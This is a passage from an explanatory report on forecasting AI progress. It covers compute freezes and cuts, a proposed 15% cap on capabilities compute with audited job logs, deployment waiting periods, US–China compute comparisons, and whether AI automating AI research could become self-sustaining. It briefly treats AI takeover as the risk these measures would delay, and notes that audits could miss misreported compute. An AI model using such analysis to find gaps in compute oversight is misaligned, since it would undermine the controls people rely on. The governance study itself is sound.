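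The starting point is now out of date. At a seven-month doubling time, horizons would have grown from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025 to about 10 hours by November 2026, but METR found horizons of up to 27 hours, though on different tasks. The spending projections were also made before investment surged in 2026.

The faster trend also casts doubt on the rule that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. Horizons now double about twice as fast as they did over 2019–2025, while growth in the world's AI compute has been fairly steady. Reinforcement learning and help from AI are likely causes of the speedup, and neither appears in the equation. A forecaster can still apply the rule to the current trend, but only by assuming that the extra speed would shrink along with compute growth.

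### A current example

A working month is about 167 hours. Starting from 27 hours, a one-month horizon at 50% reliability is

log₂(167 / 27) ≈ 2.6 doublings

away. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 9.5 months from METR's November 2026 report, until early September 2027. If compute growth halves and horizon growth halves with it, each doubling takes 7.2 months and the milestone moves to June 2028, 19 months after the report.

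Nineteen months is probably too long, because algorithmic progress would take time to slow down. Whitfill and colleagues ignore this delay because they expect it to be short. If β in the law of motion is 1, half the adjustment takes about 7 months at recent growth rates, but about 13 months once compute growth has halved. A delay of that length matters in such a short forecast. The table gives the months needed to reach a one-month horizon, assuming compute has been growing fourfold a year and algorithms 3.5-fold.

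| Growth of compute | Fixed schedule for algorithms | Research-driven, gradual adjustment (β = 1) | Research-driven, immediate adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at fourfold a year | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Halves to twofold a year | 13 | 15 | 19 |
| Stops | 20 | 67 | never |

A moderate slowdown would barely help anyone tell the fixed-schedule and research-driven views apart, since the difference between 13 and 15 months is well within the error of any forecast. The two views give clearly different timings only if compute stops growing, and even then the result depends on β. With a β of 0.2 and the same r, the 67 months in the last row would fall to about 25.

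### If compute stops growing

In the AI Futures Model, progress depends on human labor as well as experiment compute, so it continues after compute levels off. With the settings Kokotajlo used when he expected the Automated Coder in 2030, ending all growth in training and experiment compute at the start of 2027 delays that milestone to 2039. The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence rises from 1.3 years to more than five.

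If growth ends at the start of 2029 instead, the Automated Coder arrives in March 2031, only about a year later than it would without the freeze. Two extra years of threefold annual growth give companies nine times as much experiment compute, and they are closer to the Automated Coder when growth stops. But the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence still rises to about four years. A late freeze therefore delays the Automated Coder much less than an early one does, and its main effect is to lengthen takeoff. The AI Futures Project now thinks AI will probably take over AI research in 2027, so a freeze at the start of that year would now look much more like the 2029 case.

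A rough calculation with the model's parameters shows why the slowdown is gradual. Experiment compute supplies about 70% of the growth in research input, and people supply the rest. If compute stopped growing, software progress would average about half its former rate over the first decade and eventually fall to about 30% of it. Companies would also lose the gains from larger training runs, so a freeze in 2027 would make overall progress about four times slower.

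### A tenfold cut

Compute would not shrink quickly in an ordinary slump, because companies would keep the chips they already owned. *GATE* assumes that existing compute shrinks by 30% a year, so a company that bought no new chips would take more than six years to lose 90% of its compute. A law, an international agreement or an attack on data centres could reduce research compute much faster.

A 2026 calculation, using a modified version of the AI Futures Model, estimates that takeoff would be about six times slower with a tenth of the research compute (80% interval: 3.5 to 8). It compares two companies whose compute has stopped growing, one with full compute and the other with a tenth as much. A takeoff that would last two years at full compute would last about twelve years after the cut. The slowdown would be larger when compared with a company whose compute was still growing. The calculation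 assumes an equal cut to experiments, AI researchers and final training runs.

The result depends on distinguishing stocks from flows. Training compute per year is a flow that a government can cut overnight, but the ability of a company's best model is a stock built up over years. After the cut, the company still has that model and can use it for research.

*GATE*, Davidson's model and the standard AI Futures Model all calculate effective compute by multiplying the training compute accumulated so far by today's algorithmic efficiency. The two obvious ways to represent a tenfold cut in this formula both misstate the slowdown. Dividing accumulated compute by ten exaggerates it, because the best model immediately becomes much less capable. Keeping the accumulated compute and adding to it more slowly understates it, because the formula applies every new algorithm to all past training as well.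 In that case, progress falls by about half at most.

The modified version applies each algorithm only to training that happens after its discovery:

yearly increase in effective compute = T × A

Here T is training compute per year and A is algorithmic efficiency. Dividing by effective compute gives its growth rate:

growth rate of effective compute = T × A / effective compute

If T is constant, this rate settles at the growth rate of A. The right-hand side rises when effective compute grows more slowly than A and falls when it grows faster. A tenfold cut immediately reduces growth tenfold, but growth then partly recovers as algorithms improve.

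Let k be the size of the cut, ρ (rho) the factor by which research effort falls, and N the factor by which progress slows. Suppose the two companies have reached the same effective compute. For the one with less compute, T is k times smaller and the growth rate is N times smaller, so by the formula above its algorithms must be k/N times as efficient. If k is 10 and N is 6, it trains for six times as long with a tenth of the compute per year. Its total training compute is therefore 60% of the other company's, and its algorithms must be 1.7 times as efficient to compensate.

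Better algorithms are also harder to improve. According to the law of motion, the smaller company's progress is slower by a factor of ρ because it does less research, and by a further (k/N)^β because it has already made the easier discoveries:

N = ρ × (k/N)^β

Solving for N gives

N = (ρ × k^β)^(1/(1+β))

For a tenfold cut, the formula gives these slowdowns:

| Fall in research effort, ρ | β = 0.2 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
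|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3.1 | 5.0 | 7.1 |
| 5-fold | 5.6 | 7.1 | 8.4 |
| 10-fold | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If improvements never get harder to find, β is zero and N equals ρ. As β becomes very large, N approaches the full factor of ten, because better algorithms can barely make up for the missing training compute. The AI Futures Project's interviews and surveys of researchers suggest that, today, ten times as much experiment compute gives about 2.5 times as much research effort. During takeoff ρ would be higher, because AI would supply plenty of research labour, but compute for experiments would be scarce.

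If algorithms improved on a fixed schedule, progress would slow after the cut but then return to the full rate of algorithmic improvement, because that rate wouldn't depend on research. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the company would end up at most 2.1 years behind, the time algorithms need to improve tenfold. The delay has no such limit in a research-driven model, where it increases with how long takeoff would have lasted without the cut.

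The estimate of about six varies fairly little with the level of capability, ranging from 5.2 to 6 with median settings, but it falls to about 5 for a cut made two years before the Automated Coder. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing exactly how fast software is improving now. The calculation treats AI development as one endless training run. In practice, some advances require starting from scratch, which would be especially slow with a tenth of the compute, so the true slowdown could be somewhat larger.

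### Capping capabilities research at 15% of compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a smaller cut that would let companies keep all their chips. From January 2027, AI companies would use at most 15% of their compute for capabilities research, meaning any work that makes AI more capable, including experiments, training and running the AI systems that assist with them. The rest would go to customers, safety research and monitoring. They roughly estimate that this would delay the "intelligence explosion" by a year.

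In the example of a company without a cap, capabilities research takes 64% of compute and serving customers takes 19%. Another 2% both serves customers and produces training data, so 66% of compute advances capabilities. Reducing that share to 15% is a 4.4-fold cut.

A delay of about a year is plausible if total compute keeps growing. In the AI Futures Model, it grows about 2.8-fold a year, according to *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026). At that rate, after 17 months, 15% of the total would be as much compute as capabilities research used before the cap. From then on, the company would have as much compute for this research as it would have had 17 months earlier without a cap, plus any progress made in the meantime. If compute sets the pace of research, the delay must therefore be less than 17 months.

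In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) derives an exact version of this argument for a laboratory whose compute grows fourfold a year. If the laboratory stops capabilities research for a year, it can then repeat its original path with a quarter of its usual share of compute, reaching every milestone exactly one year late. Research speed in Gan's scenario rises with the square root of compute, but the result also holds for other exponents.

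The length of the delay is sensitive to three things:

- **Growth in total compute.** If it only doubled each year, capabilities research would need 26 months to regain its old level instead of 17. A cap would therefore cause a longer delay if investment were slowing at the same time.
- **The share before the cap.** A company that already used only 40% of its compute for capabilities research would regain its old level in 11 months.
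- **Honest accounting.** In the full version of the proposal, on its own website, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that strict auditing could limit errors to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported 15% could really be using 21%, and would regain its old level in 13 months.

The accounting is difficult because much safety research also makes AI more capable. Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, any work that improves capabilities would count towards the cap. Companies would log every job on their chips and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of around 30 randomly chosen projects that they had not classed as capabilities work. An outside auditor would check the figures.

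The effect of extra safety research on timing also depends on whether it takes compute from capabilities research or from customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which taking it from customers leaves capability dates unchanged. If a cap sends compute to customers, selling more AI services brings in revenue that could pay for more chips. Faster growth in total compute would then shorten the cap's delay.

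A year gained this way comes mostly early in takeoff, when it is less useful. *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), an earlier AI Futures Project proposal to reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research, acknowledges that a constant share adds most of its time while capabilities are relatively low. The group would prefer the time later, when AI is more dangerous but also more helpful with safety research. Larsen and Dean think one year is probably not enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable.

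Delaying the use of new models for research would also slow progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a leading model before using it for their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait to which Anthropic has committed delayed it by 37 days. The effect is modest because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) find that a compute cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more of its effect in the long term. They favour combining the two.

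### What a cap would cost the United States

A country that limits its own research may lose its lead over others. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, concludes that the United States could probably limit its research without unacceptable risk to its security. The analysis takes the safety case for slowing down as given and considers only American national security.

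The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, but a leading American laboratory has only about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this advantage would make the American laboratory's research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. On that estimate, research speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. An American laboratory could therefore give up much of its research compute and still keep pace.

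A 15% cap would use up slightly more than that advantage. If a Chinese laboratory also put 66% of its compute into capabilities research, an American one would need to put in 19% of its own to match it. At 15%, its research would be about 10% slower. If the Chinese laboratory put in only half, the American one could match it with 14%. A cap near 15% therefore leaves the two about level, as long as total compute on both sides grows equally fast and Chinese companies don't pool their chips. Parrack considers the objections that Chinese companies might pool their chips, that export controls might fail, and that China might overtake the United States by accident.

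The other part of the argument is that if China puts half of its compute into research and the United States matches that amount, the United States has about 17 times as much compute left as China to run AI workers in its economy and armed forces. On this view, a lead of a few months in research matters less than a lasting advantage in how much AI a country can use.

Parrack also suggests that slowing down might delay progress less than it seems. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and more careful development might have avoided some of that. Even so, avoiding a few months of setbacks would offset only part of a one-year delay. The stronger argument for slowing down is security, because a rival that steals or copies American models can erase a research lead at once.

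The current gap between the two countries fits that concern. If compute alone set the pace, a laboratory with 3.5 times less compute than its rival should be about a year behind when both grow their compute 3.3-fold a year. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months, according to Gan. Compute may matter less than these models assume, but the gap might also be smaller because Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American models and could steal algorithms. The AI Futures Project expects an American slowdown to slow China too, because there would be less to copy. It estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American progress stopped completely, so a cap that only slowed American research should leave at least a year before China caught up.

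## Can AI researchers sustain progress without growing budgets?

A freeze on budgets would delay AI much less if AI systems could keep improving one another on the chips that companies already own. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even when human labour, training compute and all other outside inputs stop growing. Under the law of motion, better AI does more research, but each improvement also makes the next one harder to find, and either effect can be stronger. The law therefore doesn't support the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that machines cleverer than people would "unquestionably" cause an intelligence explosion because they could design even better machines.

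### When AI does all the research

Suppose AI does all of a company's AI research and the company buys no more chips. If algorithmic efficiency A doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, provided that models become cheaper to run as fast as they become cheaper to train. Research input R is then proportional to A. Replacing R with A in the law of motion gives

dA/dt ∝ A^λ × A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β)

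growth rate of A ∝ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, the growth rate rises as algorithms improve. If the two are equal, growth is exponential, as under a fixed doubling rate. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls but never reaches zero.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. In the table, the first doubling takes 6 months.

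| λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% shorter | 23 months | 35 months |
| 0 | the same | 30 months | 60 months |
| −0.2 | 15% longer | 40 months | 121 months |

In the first row the doublings take 6 months, 5.2, 4.5 and so on, and even an endless series of them adds up to a finite time:

6 / (1 − 2^(−0.2)) ≈ 46 months

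In the last row they take 6 months, 6.9, 7.9 and so on, and a thousandfold improvement takes ten years.

Although r determines whether progress accelerates, it doesn't determine how quickly. A λ of 1 with a β of 0.8 gives an r of 1.25, and so does a λ of 0.25 with a β of 0.2. The doublings add up to the 46 months above with the first pair, and to almost 15 years with the second.

The 46-month figure also depends on every improvement helping with research immediately. By the twentieth doubling, a cycle of discovery and use would have to fit into 13 days. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless the time for one cycle of the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. For example, if training a new system always took three months and each system brought one doubling, the acceleration in the first row would end with the sixth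 doubling, and progress would then continue at one doubling every three months. Growth could still be faster than exponential if each new system brought a larger gain than the last, but it would not become infinite at a finite date.

### Are the returns to research above 1?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that AI researchers can probably sustain progress without growing budgets. In their example, each AI researcher writes one paper a month, and a single researcher doubles efficiency after two papers. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows down. Progress keeps accelerating only if each doubling requires less than twice as much research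 as the one before.

For real values of r, Eth and Davidson rely mostly on Epoch AI's estimates for several kinds of software:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a type of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed for training | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of these, with estimates from 0.8 to 2.4. Unpublished work by Epoch AI suggested a value at least as high for language models. These estimates mostly cover efficiency, so they leave out new abilities, which could make AI researchers better as well as cheaper to run. On the other hand, estimates based on the number of researchers alone tend to be too high. The evidence leans towards an r above 1, but not strongly enough to rule out a slowdown.

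Even if progress slows after full automation, the first year could be very fast. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips used to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected this to rise to millions within a few years. They guessed that this much extra labour might cut the doubling time of AI software from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in just under a year. The size of the initial jump in speed may therefore matter as much as r in the first year after automation.

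The fixed stock of chips is the main difficulty for their argument, because it limits experiments. Suppose research input depends on AI labour to the power a and on experiment compute to the power 1 − a. If experiment compute can't grow, research input rises only in proportion to A^a, and progress accelerates only if

a × r > 1

With equal weights, r would have to exceed 2. With compute weighted at two thirds, its share in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, r would have to exceed 3.

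Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If the same chips can run twice as many useful experiments each time A doubles, the threshold for r goes back to 1. This argument doesn't apply to ideas that must be tested at the full size of the latest model, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates conflict, so it is unclear how important such ideas are.

Training raises a similar problem, since each new generation of models can take months to train. Eth and Davidson expect more efficient algorithms to shorten those runs. But a developer who uses an efficiency gain to finish sooner can't also use it to train a more capable model, so shortening runs would use up some of the gains that drive the acceleration.

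### How much must each improvement help?

AI doesn't yet do all AI research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the help it gives today is enough for acceleration to sustain itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and multiply three quantities:

loop strength = returns to research × extra research per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic efficiency

Acceleration sustains itself if the product of the three quantities is above 1. The returns to research are set at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research input have both been growing about threefold a year. A rise of 1 in the natural logarithm of efficiency, or a 2.7-fold improvement, adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. Each point must therefore make research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met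 the condition if switching models had made its research 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that effect directly. For a rough estimate, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scores 16 points lower and was released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's engineers have since reported working about four times as fast with AI. Spreading that gain over 16 points gives

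ln(4) / 16 ≈ 9% per point

This puts the loop strength at a little under 0.6, which is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Faster engineers also raise research output by less than their own speedup, because research needs compute too.

But 9% is an average over a period when AI went from helping little to helping a lot, so the latest points could be worth much more than the first ones. In one comparison of AI research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 Claude models. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining but could become so soon.

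The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Earlier calculations that combined staff and compute gave values of r from 0.6 to 1.6. Each point would have to raise research productivity by 26% if r is 0.6, and by just under 10%, barely more than the current estimate, if r is 1.6.

### More tasks at lower cost

Tadepalli objects to treating AI labour as a single quantity, because this implies that enough first-year students could match one outstanding researcher. In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks that are hard to substitute for one another. AI can improve in capability, by taking on more of these tasks, or in efficiency, by doing more work per unit of compute on tasks it already handles. In this model, self-sustaining acceleration requires improvement in both.

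Cheaper AI labour alone isn't enough to sustain progress without growing budgets, because the tasks that still need people limit research output. With the model's default elasticity of substitution between tasks, 0.61, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would raise output at most about sixfold. Automating more tasks isn't enough by itself either, because it spreads the same chips over more work without adding to total AI labour.

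Tadepalli measures each kind of progress by a return like r, which must exceed 1. For efficiency, it is the growth rate of AI work per unit of compute divided by the growth rate of research input:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

The capability estimate uses METR's time horizons. If research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work people still do. Tadepalli counts only the 46% of horizon growth that comes from better software, because a self-sustaining acceleration can't rely on larger training runs.

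| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations with a return above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

In another 37% of the simulations, AI takes over tasks fast enough but doesn't become cheap enough. The reverse happens in only 7%. Efficiency is therefore the more likely bottleneck, so faster growth in time horizons since the calibration would barely change the result.

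Tadepalli warns that 49% is the share of simulations in which an intelligence explosion occurs, not the probability of one. The central estimate of the return for efficiency is so close to 1 that a different measure of research input can lower it below 1. The estimate uses a growth rate of 0.86 for research input, which counts only staff. Including research compute would raise that rate to about 1.15 and lower the return to 0.8. With the staff-only rate, the estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year would raise the return to 2.7.

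The model also leaves out experiment compute, which makes acceleration look easier. But it makes acceleration look harder by counting an AI system that chose research directions better than any person as only a cheaper researcher. Better choices could matter far more than lower costs. The model also assumes that some tasks always remain for people, so it doesn't apply to a company that has fully automated its research.

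### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All of these calibrations use data from before AI did much research. METR looked directly for the effect of AI doing research in its November 2026 assessment. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI.

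METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had doubled in speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025. The main public evidence is that Anthropic's index scores rose an estimated 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

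METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR is confident the cause is not faster growth in training compute. Tadepalli suspects experiment compute, which is a separate input and so isn't ruled out. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

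Outsiders can't check these judgements. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz points out that the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts. METR had full access to this evidence but found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

A comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), added after METR's assessment, offers a different explanation, which is that Anthropic may have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and then stayed at the new rate. Anthropic's progress did not speed up in this way until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. If AI help had caused a further acceleration, nostalgebraist argues, the leading edge of the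 field should have sped up twice and now be moving about four times as fast as before, but each company sped up only once.

The lower estimate for all developers fits this explanation, since one company catching up would raise its own pace more than that of the whole field. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it credits AI for progress still being fast a year later. Its reasons are in the redacted evidence.

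Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it applies when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models. However, meeting the threshold doesn't show that progress would keep accelerating without more chips and staff, because the threshold concerns only how fast progress is.

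### How much faster must researchers be working?

Cotra points out that AI has to speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the overall pace, because capability also depends on training compute, which AI assistance doesn't directly increase. If algorithms normally supply half of the growth in effective compute, they must advance three times as fast for the total to double, or 2.5 times as fast if they supply two thirds. To allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the acceleration, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

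If labour and experiment compute matter equally, research output rises with the square root of labour. Making algorithms advance two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Several months at the faster pace would use up the easiest discoveries, so Cotra raises the requirement to about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12-fold from internal models.

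The match with the staff reports is encouraging, but it depends on giving labour a weight of one half. In Kwa's simpler forecasting model, the exponent on labour is around 0.2. With that exponent, ten times as much labour would make algorithms improve only about 1.6 times as fast, which is too little to explain a doubling of overall progress.

The new reports do suggest that AI's help is growing quickly. Moving from a fourfold to a 12-fold speedup would meet the 15% condition for that period if the models gained no more than about seven index points in between, or about two and a half if labour makes up only a third of research input. But both speedups are informal staff estimates, and nobody has established that they measure the same thing.

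### Faster progress is not always self-sustaining

If AI doubled a company's research input once and then got no better at research, algorithms would at first improve twice as fast, assuming λ is 1. But the company would also use up the easier discoveries sooner, and algorithmic growth would slow to its earlier rate, r times the growth rate of research input. If r is 1, algorithms would end up twice as efficient as they would otherwise have been. When efficiency triples every year, that is a permanent lead of about eight months.

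AI help that improves along with the models can raise the rate for longer. Let L be the loop strength, so that a 1% improvement in algorithms leads, through better AI researchers, to a further improvement of L%. That improvement leads to another, and the total is

1 + L + L² + L³ + … = 1 / (1 − L)

If L is 0.5, the total is 2, and algorithms eventually improve twice as fast as they would without AI's help. If the company stops adding chips or people, progress slows, because each improvement produces a smaller one. When L reaches 1, the series no longer has a finite total, and AI can keep progress going by itself.

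The pace can therefore double even if the loop is well below the threshold. At Anthropic, this may require an L of only about 0.4, because larger training runs also make AI more useful for research. This rough calculation assumes an r of 1, other research inputs that triple each year, training compute that grows fivefold, and algorithms that advance 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. It also assumes that the company has settled onto a steady path, which a single year of faster progress can't establish. The true L could be lower if early AI help produced a temporary jump, or higher if much of its effect is still to come.

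The loop strength can also change. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up progress until it runs out of the kinds of improvements it is good at finding. For example, if a low-level program already uses half of a chip's capacity, AI can at most double the program's speed. If two training steps use equal amounts of compute, eliminating the compute used by one only halves the total. AI would then have to improve the other step for progress to continue.

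Acceleration could also stay within a narrow range of abilities. AI could become much better at mathematics, programming and improving its own algorithms, where computers can check the results, while improving more slowly at less well-defined work. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a broad acceleration. METR's finding covers only well-specified tasks, so it can't show whether the current acceleration is narrow or broad.

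### Naam's objections

Ramez Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, and he expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, September 2026), he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive AI results bring sharply diminishing returns, and that companies need exponentially more resources just to maintain the pace. He also saw no signs of acceleration.

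Naam uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues to describe the strength of the loop, but their own estimate is closer to the threshold than his. Less generous inputs to the model easily produce a gap as large as Naam's. If labour makes up a third of research input, a fourfold speedup of engineers raises research effort by only about 3% per index point, a fifth of what the condition requires. If the true speedup is only twofold, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the increase is about 1.4% and the loop is roughly 11 times too weak.

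METR's assessment, published six weeks later, is the strongest evidence against Naam's claim about acceleration. Naam had to rely on public models. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at those could still see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise steady pace, but that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit this pattern. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7-fold to 1.9-fold.

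This doesn't refute Naam's estimate of the loop's strength. A loop 5 to 10 times too weak has an L of 0.1 to 0.2. Under the same assumptions as before, it would make overall progress about 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast. That is hard to reconcile with METR's central estimate, which is well above it, but not with the lower end of METR's range. METR said that a figure nearer 1.3 would not be surprising, and AI may not be responsible for all of the acceleration.

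Naam and Cotra disagree less about diminishing returns than their opposing conclusions suggest. Naam argues that companies may need better AI just to keep up the current pace. Cotra makes almost the same point, arguing that at a faster rate of discovery, the human workforce no longer grows quickly enough to offset the rising difficulty. She still expects AI's contribution to keep growing, and says that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. It compounds only if L exceeds 1, and a year of faster progress is not enough to establish that, because Anthropic's other inputs also grew during that year.

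Naam's objection about real research is the hardest to answer with the published data. OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly than benchmark trends implied, and METR measured progress mainly on tasks with clear answers. If the parts of AI research that are hard to check also limit its speed, benchmark scores could accelerate for some time without strengthening the feedback loop. Naam says he could be wrong and calls for better data. Lorica also thinks it is unclear how far METR's findings apply to more complex work, but considers the central result significant.
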